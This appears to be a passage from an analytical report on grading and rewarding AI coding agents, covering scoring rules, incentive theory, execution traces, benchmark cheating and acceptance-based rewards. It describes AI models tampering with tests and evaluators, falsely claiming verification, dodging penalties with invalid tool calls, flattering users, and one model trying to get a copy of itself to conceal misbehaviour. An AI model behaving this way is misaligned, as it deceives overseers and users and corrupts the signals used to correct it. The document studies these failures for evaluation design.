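The maintenance contract was an interest the adviser already had, but a requester can also create one merely by acting on the report. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, model an agent that privately knows the chance that an action will succeed and reports a probability. A proper scoring rule rewards the agent for accuracy, but the agent also values permission to act, which an approval rule grants based on the same report. Lovén and Tarkoma credit the underlying conflict to earlier work by Boutilier, and their own result concerns the requester's choice of rule.

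Suppose the requester wants to approve any plan with at least a 0.4 chance of success, the accuracy payment is a Brier score, and approval is worth 0.09 to the adviser. If the requester approves every plan reported at 0.4 or more, an adviser whose plan has a true chance of 0.2 loses an expected 0.04 in accuracy payment by claiming 0.4, but gains 0.09 from approval. The same exaggeration benefits any adviser whose plan has a true chance between 0.1 and 0.4.

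A straight-line rule, under which the chance of approval rises evenly with the report, does not avoid this sorting problem, because it sometimes approves weak plans and refuses strong ones. Under the Brier score, such a rule does inflate all reports by the same amount, as long as none reaches the end of the scale, and the requester could subtract that amount. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that whenever perfect sorting is possible, the requester's best rule is never a straight line, and any rule that sorts perfectly makes some advisers misreport.

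The requester can still make the right decisions by raising the approval threshold to 0.7. An adviser at exactly 0.4 would lose (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09 by claiming 0.7, which equals the value of approval. Advisers below 0.4 tell the truth and accept refusal, while those between 0.4 and 0.7 all claim 0.7. The requester therefore approves exactly the plans it wanted to approve, without needing to know how common good plans are. The approval rule need not jump from refusal to approval at 0.7, but it must rise steeply enough below that point.

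However, the reports lose information, so someone who later uses them to decide how closely to monitor each migration can't distinguish a true chance of 0.45 from one of 0.69. Setting the right bar also requires knowing what approval is worth to advisers. If its real value is 0.16, advisers with chances as low as 0.3 will claim 0.7. If the value is above 0.36, even a bar of 1 won't keep out every adviser whose chance is below 0.4.

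In the model, the adviser is rewarded for accuracy whether or not the requester approves its plan, so refused plans must produce an outcome too. That might hold if a refused agent carries out the plan under supervision, but a migration that nobody attempts has no result to score. Della Penna points out that ordinary proper scoring fails when the requester always follows the advice and sees only the outcome of the chosen plan. One known remedy is to choose the plan at random some of the time, though this sometimes means choosing a worse one.

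### Requirements that the tests omit

These results all concern what an adviser says, but incomplete tests also affect how it does the work. Economists have studied this for decades as a problem between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, whose work the principal can only partly observe.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers a principal who sees a result that depends on both the agent's effort and luck. In one example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run before it breaks down. The principal can pay him by running time, but this exposes him to risk, which he dislikes. Holmstrom shows that any further information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. Bonuses and penalties should depend on how strongly the evidence suggests that the agent did or did not put in the expected effort.

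According to lecture notes from Duke University (2025), the exception is that a second signal adds nothing if the first is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the first already contains everything the two together reveal about the action. In the migration, rerunning a deterministic test adds nothing, but a log showing whether the adviser rehearsed a rollback adds information that the test result doesn't contain. In theory, when a requirement is omitted, the requester should look for a signal of the missing work, even a noisy one, and base part of the pay on it.

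That advice has limits. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018) note that Holmstrom's condition relies on the first-order approach, which checks only whether small changes in effort would benefit the agent, and they derive a condition that also covers large changes. An adviser may well be tempted to make a large change, such as skipping the rollback work entirely. Holmstrom's signals also reflect the agent's action, but an adviser may be able to write a flattering signal directly. Della Penna describes the paid report as the adversarial inversion of Holmstrom's principle because it is the signal the adviser controls most. Adding a component to the label can therefore add both information and leakage.

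In Holmstrom's model, the agent chooses a single level of effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, let the agent divide effort among several tasks, some of which the principal can measure better than others. In their main case, the agent's cost depends only on total effort, so a bonus for one task draws effort away from the rest. They illustrate this with proposals to pay teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to drill the basic skills on the exams.

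Their model predicts that an adviser will neglect rollback when only the data transfer affects pay. Suppose an adviser on a flat fee would spend seven hours on the transfer and three on rollback. A bonus for passing the tests rewards extra hours on the transfer but none on rollback, so the adviser moves those three hours to the transfer. A bigger bonus strengthens this incentive. This can happen even if the adviser influences nobody and is completely honest, including when forecasting the test results.

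Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for tasks that compete with it for the agent's attention. A fixed wage can be best even when part of the job can be measured well. This works only if the agent will do a reasonable job without a bonus, as a provider hoping for repeat business might. A fixed wage has no counterpart when the label is a training reward, because a model that receives the same reward for every attempt learns nothing from it.

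Dividing the work is another remedy. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the principal should give the easily measured tasks to one agent, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to a second agent, with weaker incentives. A requester could pay one adviser for the data transfer based on test results, and pay another a flat fee for rollback and security. The two jobs could be only partly separated, since a rollback plan depends on how the transfer works.

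Baker's 1992 model covers effort that goes to the wrong cases rather than the wrong tasks. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, the measure in his model is an imperfect proxy for the agent's real contribution, so the agent misallocates effort across circumstances. The principal should respond with weaker incentives than standard theory recommends. Applied to hidden tests, the model predicts that an adviser will work hardest on migrations where effort changes the test result, even if other migrations matter more to the requester. To do this, the adviser must know privately which cases have weak tests, the same knowledge that defeats the surrogate correction.

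### What the theory assumes

The guarantee *m* > D + 2Lε applies to an adviser that works out which report earns the highest reward and submits it. A language model may fail to find a lie that would increase its reward, or may misreport when honesty would earn more. Training can also produce behaviour that exploits a label without the model calculating this, so experiments are needed to show how trained models respond. Della Penna proposes experiments that would vary leakage and measure its effect on the honest report's advantage, but his results are mathematical.

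The guarantee also applies to each adviser only when the others report faithfully. If several advisers coordinate, or one firm enters under several names, the group can control the outcome even if no adviser influences its own label. Payments must also have a finite range. The logarithmic score, another common proper scoring rule, has no lower limit unless the requester imposes one. Without that limit, L is infinite and the condition fails if there is any leakage.

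ε is undefined until the requester declares a reference label. For systems without one, Della Penna constructs a substitute by running the same evaluator on a stand-in report, drawn at random from a set fixed in advance. The leakage measured against this substitute is at most twice what the best possible reference would give. Because the substitute comes from the same evaluator, it shares any bias that applies to every report. A requester who relies on it can therefore measure the adviser's influence over the label but will miss a fixed bias, which in the worst case does twice as much harm.

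## What can execution traces show that tests cannot?

Hidden tests check only the finished work, so two identical patches get the same verdict even if one adviser worked out the fix and the other copied it. Execution traces can reveal this difference because they show how each adviser arrived at its patch.

How the adviser reached its answer matters to a requester who wants to use the adviser again. If it copied the answer, passing the tests is poor evidence of how it will do on the next migration, where there may be nothing to copy. Some harm also doesn't show in the final state. An adviser could send customer records to an outside service for a quick check and then delete the copy, and the new database would still pass every test.

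Traces can also show that a failure came from the software running a model rather than from the model itself. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, tested the model gpt-oss-20b on chemistry questions that required it to look up data with tools. By outcomes alone, it scored 52%. The traces showed that the software serving the model had often returned its tool requests as plain text instead of carrying them out. On the runs that the software handled correctly, the model scored 97%.

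### Recorded and self-written evidence

A trace usually mixes material from two sources. The system that runs the adviser records commands, file changes and network calls, while the adviser writes the explanations, summaries and stated reasoning. An adviser can write "I rehearsed the rollback" without having done so, but the system records a rollback command only if the adviser runs one.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) describes an agent that needed information from an online list of artworks. The execution trace shows that the page returned only part of its introduction and none of the list. The agent wrote that the article stated its answer directly and that it had verified everything, and it received full credit. A grader who saw only the agent's account would have had no reason to doubt it.

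Recorded evidence has this advantage only if the requester or a neutral party keeps the record. A log that a provider supplies from its own machines is part of its own report. The adviser also chooses which actions to take, so if it knows that a rollback rehearsal earns a better label, it can run one too trivial to fail, though this takes more work than writing a sentence.

What a model writes about its own work is still useful evidence, particularly when it counts against the model. A plan to copy the answer, written in the model's working notes, is stronger evidence than a later assurance that it copied nothing. This holds only while the model has no reason to censor its notes. METR (2026) approves of OpenAI's practice of not training models against their chain of thought (the reasoning they write before acting) because such training would pressure them to hide their intentions.

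### Penalising shortcuts during training

The Qwen team used execution traces to correct a training reward. The team had already removed later changes from each code repository's history and disabled network access for tasks that did not need it. *The Verification Horizon* reports that an automated review of the traces still found many attempts in which the team's Qwen-Turbo model did something other than ordinary debugging. The table shows how often these attempts passed the tests. The pass rate for all attempts was 60.0%.

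| Behaviour found in the trace | Share of all attempts | Pass rate when it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up an outside fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Patching with the evaluator in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Fitting the work to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |

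Only retrieving the solution was associated with a clearly higher pass rate. The team interprets this as evidence that its precautions had reduced the reward for the behaviours in the lower rows. Alternatively, the model may have tampered mostly when it was stuck, in which case tampering could improve its chances on a hard task and still be associated with a low pass rate. The table can't distinguish these explanations because it compares attempts at different tasks.

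The team then added a monitor that checked each trace for known shortcuts, such as opening a page that reveals the original fix, and reduced the reward when it found one. An AI reviewer periodically looked through recent traces for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor.

The team tested the resulting model on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and the multilingual version of SWE-bench, and compared it with a model trained without the monitor. On average, 28.57% of attempts by the model trained without the monitor passed the tests but triggered the monitor, compared with 0.56% for the model trained with it. Attempts that passed without triggering the monitor, which the team calls clean resolutions, made up 40.22% of the first model's attempts and 60.53% of the second's.

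The paper's introduction attributes these changes to both the monitor and the quality judge that screens out mismatched tasks. However, the experiment varied only the monitor, and the team had tested the screening on a different version of the model. The figures therefore support monitoring during training but don't show what the quality judge contributed.

The two kinds of pass total 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it. The total was lower with the monitor on all three benchmarks. A developer who looked only at test results would have concluded that monitoring made the model worse.

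The same monitor penalised a list of behaviours during training and checked for them in the final evaluation. A shortcut missing from the list would therefore go unpunished in training, and a resolution that used it would count as clean. The regular reviews reduce this risk, but they rely on an AI reviewer noticing the new shortcut. A clean resolution may also be a faulty patch that passed weak tests, since the monitor examines how the model produced the patch and not whether it is correct.

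### Deliberate exploitation and weak tests

A pass can be undeserved even if the agent did nothing dishonest. Luo and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, reviewed 3,810 passing attempts from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. They call a pass unearned if the attempt did not solve the intended task. They count an unearned pass as a violation only if the trace shows a specific way of exploiting or deceiving the evaluation, evidence that the agent chose it knowingly, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. Acts that are deceptive by nature need no separate evidence of intent.

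The artwork case does not meet this standard. The agent probably made up some of its claims, but nothing in the trace shows that it was targeting a known weakness in the grading or that the claims caused the pass. In another case, an agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file when the grading criteria required an existing one. Luo and colleagues treat both cases as verifier failures.

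A benchmark's maintainer can use this distinction to decide what to repair. On 104 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex had unearned passes on 31, of which only 2 were violations. Its later GPT-5.6 Sol had them on 73, of which 71 were violations. Better tests would address most of GPT-5.1 Codex's unearned passes, while GPT-5.6 Sol's mainly require blocking access to the answers. Both models passed all 104 tasks, which suggests the sample favoured tasks they could pass, so these rates may not hold for the whole benchmark.

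Violations then became much rarer. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next model in the comparison, had none on the 96 tasks it passed. Among Anthropic's models, the rate rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. The rate counts only passed tasks, so it can fall when a model stops exploiting a task and fails it instead. This explains only a little of the drop, because Fable 5 had violations on 67% of the tasks both models passed.

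Luo and colleagues kept each evaluation's original settings, so some agents may have had access to old solutions or the internet that others lacked. They therefore do not attribute the fall to better-behaved models.

To make these judgments, one language model labelled each trace, a second argued the opposite case, and a third settled disagreements. As a check, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 traces and agreed on whether the pass was earned in 34 of them (87%). But Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.25. The models' labels matched the researchers' in all 31 cases where the two researchers agreed on the full classification, though these were presumably the clearer cases.

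A trace also shows only the routes that agents have already used. After the researchers blocked the route recorded for one SWE-bench Pro task, replaying the agent's actions no longer retrieved the protected material, but one of seven new attempts reached it another way. The researchers had to remove a second copy and test the task again.

### Errors in reading a trace

Someone has to decide how to label an execution trace, and simple rules for doing so can be badly wrong. Adeniji and colleagues gave eight models school-level arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. Because they knew the correct result of each call, they could compare the models' behaviour with the labels automatic detectors gave it.

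One detector counted a result as verified when the model sent the same expression to the calculator again. In one trace, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the model continued with 6. The detector recorded no verification, although the model had corrected the error. Such silent corrections made up between 10% and 85% of the classifiable calculator errors, depending on the model. These shares are approximate because the rule for finding silent corrections also misclassifies some cases.

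The detector also marked traces as verified when a human reviewer found no real verification in them. The reported disagreements imply that the reviewer accepted only 4 of the 16 traces that the detector marked as verified. In most of the other 12, the model had repeated a calculation for some other reason, such as being stuck in a loop. The detector agreed with the reviewer on 67 of 81 traces (82.7%), but the reviewer found real verification in only 6, so a detector that always answered "no" would have agreed on 75. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.29.

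The reviewer was one of the researchers, had chosen the traces and could see the automatic labels. Two other people then labelled a random sample without seeing those labels, and their kappa for verification was also 0.29. Part of the problem is therefore that people do not share a clear idea of what verification looks like in a trace.

A model that checks results on one task may not check them on another. When the models used the same calculator in chemistry problems, where the numbers are hard to work out mentally, none of them repeated a faulty calculation. They used the wrong result in 63% of classifiable cases, compared with 11% in arithmetic for the same models. The size and type of the errors differed between the tasks, so the researchers claim only the direction of the change.

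A language model can interpret a trace more flexibly than a fixed rule can. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested this on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline and retail customers under a written policy. Im ran 2,160 conversations and scored each in several ways. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the required actions with an answer key. A language model judge read the conversation and the log of tool calls without seeing the key.

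Im also used a simple check at the point of commitment, when the agent changes the database. It compares whether the task called for a change with whether the trace shows one. If the policy forbids a cancellation and the agent cancels the booking anyway, the check reports a premature commitment.

The judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time but agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 92.3% of the conversations that native scoring failed. Because its verdicts rarely change, asking it again would resolve few of these disagreements.

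Two people, one of them Im, labelled a sample of 120 conversations without seeing any automatic verdict. The table compares the methods with these two people's final labels. The agreement figures are weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations. The judges read full transcripts.

| Evaluator | Agreement on whether the agent handled the request correctly | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
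|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 82% | 0 | 9 |
| Check at the point of commitment | 77% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 60% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 74% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, with the policy | 58% | 0 | 40 |

The judges could see the forbidden changes in the log of tool calls, but the weaker judge still passed nearly all of them. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the policy made it much stricter. It caught every forbidden change but also failed most of the good conversations. Im used judges from only one vendor, and judges from other vendors might do better.

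Native scoring caught all 11 forbidden changes without using an execution trace, because each left the database in the wrong state. The commitment check is useful mainly where nobody has written a full answer key, since it needs only one fact about each task. That fact isn't enough to determine whether the agent changed the right thing. The check caught 24 of the 53 conversations in which the human labellers found a wrong decision about changing data. In most of the conversations it missed, the task required a change, but the agent made it with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

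No automatic method was better at judging whether the agent had complied with the policy than assuming that it always had. The final state is also weak evidence of compliance. Im cites a study of the airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that 8% to 17% of calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final state was correct.

Shortening a trace can remove the evidence that a verdict depends on. Im also tested a model that had to approve each change before the agent made it. In one case, the model repeatedly rejected a legitimate change to an order because its input did not show that the order was still pending. The status appeared 950 characters into a tool result, and the software had given the model only the first 800.

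### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when a trace shows that an agent cheated, someone must decide how to label the run. METR faced this decision in June 2026, when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR tests a model on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

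METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting faults in the evaluation or using a strategy the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR labelled those runs.

| Label for runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
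|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same runs of the same model. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement of what the model can do.

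Each label depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the runs as failures makes sense if the aim is to reward only legitimate work, but it understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes assumes it could have solved them all. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. The trace can't show whether the model could have solved a task honestly, because it contains no honest attempt. A requester could get one by closing the loophole and running the task again.

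The rule for such runs therefore belongs in the procedure the requester announces beforehand. If the evaluator chooses the rule after seeing the results, anyone with a stake in the score has a reason to argue for a particular choice. METR already had a standard rule and published the alternatives beside it. A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

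All three estimates also depend on METR having found the cheating, because a run with undetected cheating counts as a success under every rule. METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, and said it could become more concerned if later models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents that included the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A fall in the number of flagged traces, like the one Luo and colleagues found for GPT-6 Astra, could therefore mean that a model cheats less, has fewer opportunities to cheat or hides it better.

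## What does the requester's acceptance measure?

The main argument for using acceptance as a label is that a requester may refuse a migration for a reason nobody thought to write into a test or trace monitor. Only the requester knows the intent that tests approximate. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from a study of AI-written pull requests that claimed to make open-source software faster.

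In the first, the coding agent Copilot added a cache, a store of recent results, so that the program GitButler wouldn't keep looking up the same user's name and email address. The maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because the project already had a system that could cache such values. In the second, Copilot postponed some slow start-up work until a program received its first command, and reported that loading time fell from about 170 to 13 milliseconds. The maintainer replied that every session issues that command, so the work would still have to run. Testing the new code on its own would not have revealed either problem.

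Acceptance is also the decision the adviser is trying to secure. When the label records only that decision, Della Penna's separation excludes nothing, and whatever persuades the requester also raises the adviser's score.

### Clicks, merges and payments

Requesters accept work in several ways, and they know different amounts about it when they do.

| What the requester does | What it suggests about the work | What the requester usually can't see yet |
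|---|---|---|
| Clicks to accept a suggestion | It looked right and saved some typing | Whether the code works |
| Merges a pull request | Someone with authority was willing to take the change on | How it behaves on inputs nobody tried |
| Keeps an edit over time | Nobody found a good enough reason to remove it | Faults that nobody has run into |
| Complains or asks for a correction | Something visibly went wrong | Faults without a visible symptom |
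| Pays | The work met the terms, or a dispute wasn't worth the trouble | Faults that appear after payment |

An edit that has stayed in the code for a month has had more chances to fail than one the user just accepted, but it may also have stayed because nobody uses that part of the program. A lack of complaints is just as ambiguous, since a user who gives up and rewrites the code by hand may never say so.

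Rejections are also hard to interpret. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason in 61% of the 480 rejected pull requests they read. The agent Devin had closed 37 of them itself with a standard message about inactivity, and 26 of those 37 had no human comments. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 92 rejected pull requests that developers had made with Anthropic's Claude Code and found no explanation for 59. Another 11 were rejected in favor of a different solution, and developers had opened 5 only to trigger automatic checks. A designer who records every closed pull request as a fail will therefore fail some work that nobody judged.

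### Merged fixes that did not deliver

Speed improvements are a good test of what a merge shows, because someone else can measure the claimed speedup. Qi and colleagues identified 1,262 pull requests meant to fix a performance problem among 71,677 written by AI. Maintainers had merged 57% of those that were no longer open.

The researchers then selected 30 merged fixes that changed a test. They rebuilt each program as it stood before and after the fix and ran the same operation at three workload sizes, 12 times per version at each size. They counted a fix as delivering an improvement if, at the largest workload, it cut typical resource use by at least 5%, the difference was statistically clear, and the result was consistent with any figure given in the pull request.

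Eighteen fixes achieved the claimed gain, and three made the program faster but by less than claimed. Six others showed no significant gain of at least 5%, and the remaining three made the program slower. The result often depended on the workload. One fix was 9% slower than the old code on the four items in its own test but 4.8 times as fast on 600 items.

Qi and colleagues also generated tests for the changed lines and compared the two versions' outputs. In 14 of the 30 cases, the fix changed the program's behaviour in a way its description did not mention. In 10 of these, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs that the function was meant to handle. One fix changed a rate limiter, which restricts how often each client may use a service. The new limiter let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active. Another fix changed a permission check so that a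 role could lose access it should have inherited.

The submitted tests were of little help to maintainers. Of the 28 test sets that ran on the old code, 17 passed, so they would have passed with or without the fix. Only 2 of the 30 fixes came with tests that failed on the old code for a performance reason.

Qi and colleagues picked the 30 fixes by hand, choosing ones they could rebuild and measure reliably. This favoured small, self-contained changes, whose gains disappear most easily, so nine failures out of 30 may overstate the rate among merged fixes generally. They also re-ran 23 rejected fixes. Only six achieved at least half the claimed gain or, where the claim had no number, a speed-up of at least 1.2 times. These results don't establish that maintainers can recognise the better fixes, because the tests of rejected fixes used only three runs per version and mostly workloads that an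 AI agent had invented. The researchers warn against comparing the two groups.

Maintainers also merge work with faults that an automatic tool could have detected. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) examines 438 AI-written pull requests meant to reorganise code without changing what it does. Maintainers merged 322, including 129 that added warnings from a code-quality checker and 27 that added warnings from a security checker. Most of the new warnings were about things like overlong lines, and the security findings were mainly risky habits rather than severe vulnerabilities. Many of these pull requests also removed older problems, so merging them may have been reasonable.

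Merges seem to carry some information about the code. Qi and colleagues formed 40 pairs, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project, and asked a Claude Opus model which it would merge. Without seeing the outcomes, it chose the merged fix in 33 pairs. It mostly explained its choices by saying that the fix was easier to read and replaced existing code instead of adding new machinery. The model may have seen some of these public pull requests in training, and some merged versions included improvements made during review. Even so, the result suggests that a merge is better evidence that a patch is easy to incorporate than that it makes the program faster.

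### The same work from a different author

Watanabe and colleagues compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code with 567 that the same developers wrote without it for the same projects. Projects accepted 83.8% of the AI-assisted group and 91.0% of the human group. Among accepted pull requests, 54.9% of the AI-assisted ones and 58.5% of the human ones needed no revision. The gap is fairly small, perhaps because developers discarded the agent's worst work before submitting.

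The gap in merge rates was much larger in five projects where Qi and colleagues compared 1,059 agent pull requests, almost all by Devin, with 953 human ones. The projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the humans'. Most of this difference arose because many human contributors merged their own work without anyone else's approval, which Devin could not do. If only merges by someone other than the author count, the rates are 39% for agents and 35% for humans. In both groups, projects merged about 95% of the pull requests that another person had approved.

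Authorship still appears to have mattered in some cases. In crewAI, a tool for building groups of AI agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated text in a model's instructions. A maintainer's account posted a review written by AI agents, no approval followed, and Devin closed the pull request eight days later. Four weeks after that, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change in seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later. A label based on merging would have marked the same edit as a failure when Devin proposed it and a success when the human developer did.

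In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 people with code review experience how willing they would be to accept various changes without further explanation. Respondents were to assume that each change had passed the automatic tests. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

| Type of change | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
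| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring with no change in behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several operations at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The full five-level ratings were significantly lower for AI authors on all eight types. Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps as upper bounds on the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation. Reviewers also reported what they expect to do, which may differ from what they actually do.

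Treating identical code differently can be reasonable. In the same survey, 41.8% of respondents wanted evidence, before reviewing an AI-written change, that a known human would maintain it. A patch whose author will answer questions next year is more valuable to a project than the same patch from an account that closes its own pull requests after a week. But if the label is supposed to measure the code, the author's identity introduces a fixed bias. A designer can hide that identity, as METR did, but reviewers' decisions will still be noisy. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged.

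A project's past merge rate for agent pull requests also predicted acceptance. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Projects accepted 51% of fixes that came with a performance test or benchmark and 58% of fixes with no test change, a difference that could easily be chance. An adviser's acceptance rate therefore depends heavily on where it submits its work. The link with past merge rates does not prove favouritism, because projects with a high merge rate may have received better work, and some belonged to people merging the output of their own agents.

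### Training on users' reactions

Acceptance costs almost nothing to collect, which makes it attractive as a training reward. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained its suggestion model this way. The model, Tab, predicts what a programmer will do next and shows a suggestion that the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example in which the company wants to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns on average

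0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.25. The model therefore learns when to stay silent without having to state a probability.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the two models handled similar requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with fewer interruptions. That is a benefit, but the figures don't show whether the accepted code was any better.

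Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects users' responses, converts them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. In a comparison between users of different versions, edits persisted in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The company gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and both measures closely resemble the kind of feedback it used for training. These results are therefore better evidence that the method changes the user responses it targets than that it improves the code.

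Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative feedback. The model works by requesting tools such as a file reader or a command line. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid requests, so an invalid request never led to a penalty. Composer began sending invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. With the numbers from the Tab example, a task with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.15, so Composer does better if the attempt is discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

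The second method was harder to call a fault. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants the model to ask when an instruction is ambiguous, but the reward gave the model no reason to stop asking. Jackson and colleagues say that editing rates would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Tab had benefited from the same incentive to stay silent. A programmer can keep typing when Tab shows nothing, but a requester who asked Composer for an edit still needs one.

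Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with cheating with real users than in a simulated test, because people trying to finish a job notice when a model isn't helping. This probably holds when a model refuses to work. The argument is less reassuring when users enjoy the behaviour that raises the reward.

### Approval and agreement

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. It wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check,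 and it acknowledged that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

A trial with a small share of users had looked favourable. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release. Several changes arrived together, so we can't tell from this case how much the ratings alone contributed. Still, the case shows that a second round of user approval is a poor check on a model trained partly on user approval, since both share the same bias.

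Canice Prendergast's economics paper *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) studies a similar problem among employees. In its model, a worker investigates a question for a manager. The manager can't observe the truth directly, so he compares the worker's findings with his own impression. If the worker has some idea of what the manager thinks, she can earn more by slanting her report towards that view.

Suppose an adviser's evidence suggests that the migration will take ten weeks. The requester will later form its own estimate and reduce the adviser's pay in proportion to the square of the gap between the two figures. The adviser therefore does best by reporting the estimate it expects the requester to reach. If it knows nothing about the requester's views, its own evidence is the best guide to that estimate, so it reports ten. But if a remark in the brief leads it to expect an estimate of seven,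 it reports seven. The requester then gets its own opinion back and may take the agreement as confirmation.

Larger payments make the adviser investigate harder, but they also make it more valuable for the adviser to agree with the requester. Prendergast shows that a firm may therefore prefer weaker incentives, accepting less effort in return for more honest reports. A requester can also limit what the adviser learns about its expectations. It has to disclose what it wants, such as a migration that it can roll back, but it need not disclose how long it expects the work to take or which provider it prefers.

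### When the requester has something to gain

If payment depends on acceptance, the requester can also be dishonest, by refusing sound work to avoid paying for it. This is especially easy with plans and code, because the requester may still have a copy after refusing them. Suppose a migration costs $30,000 and the requester can use the code either way. Refusing it saves the whole amount, and the only deterrent is the risk of a dispute or of losing future advisers. In the crewAI case, the project refused a pull request and later adopted the same change from someone else, although nobody there appears to have been avoiding a payment.

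One remedy is to have the requester pay the full amount into a fund in advance and to refund none of the money withheld from the adviser. The requester then gains nothing from a false refusal. The central pool in the Gujarat audit experiment similarly ended each plant's control over its auditor's pay. However, without a refund, the requester also saves nothing by catching faulty work, so it has less reason to look closely.

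Requesters already have reasons to approve work without reviewing it. In an earlier example, about 17% of the migrations that passed the hidden tests were faulty. If a fault costs the requester $20,000, a review that finds every fault prevents an average loss of 0.17 × $20,000 = $3,400. If the review costs $4,000, a requester who wants to save money will skip it. Better advisers make this more likely, because a review prevents less loss when faults are rarer. An approval that follows the test result adds no information, yet a combined label may count it as a second opinion.

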